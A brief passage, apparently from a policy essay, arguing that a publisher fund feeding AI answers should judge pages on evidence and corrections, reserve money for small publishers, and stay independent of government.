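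The fund risks rewarding only well-known publishers. Filters already pose a similar problem. Martinez notes that strict ones may penalize small publishers who honestly describe their own products, while loose ones favour anyone who can publish in bulk. A fund could reduce this bias by judging each page on its evidence and corrections policy, and by setting aside money for publishers without a licensing deal. It should also be independent of government, because a ministry that pays for the only page on a subject has nearly as much influence over AI answers as a vendor who writes the page.
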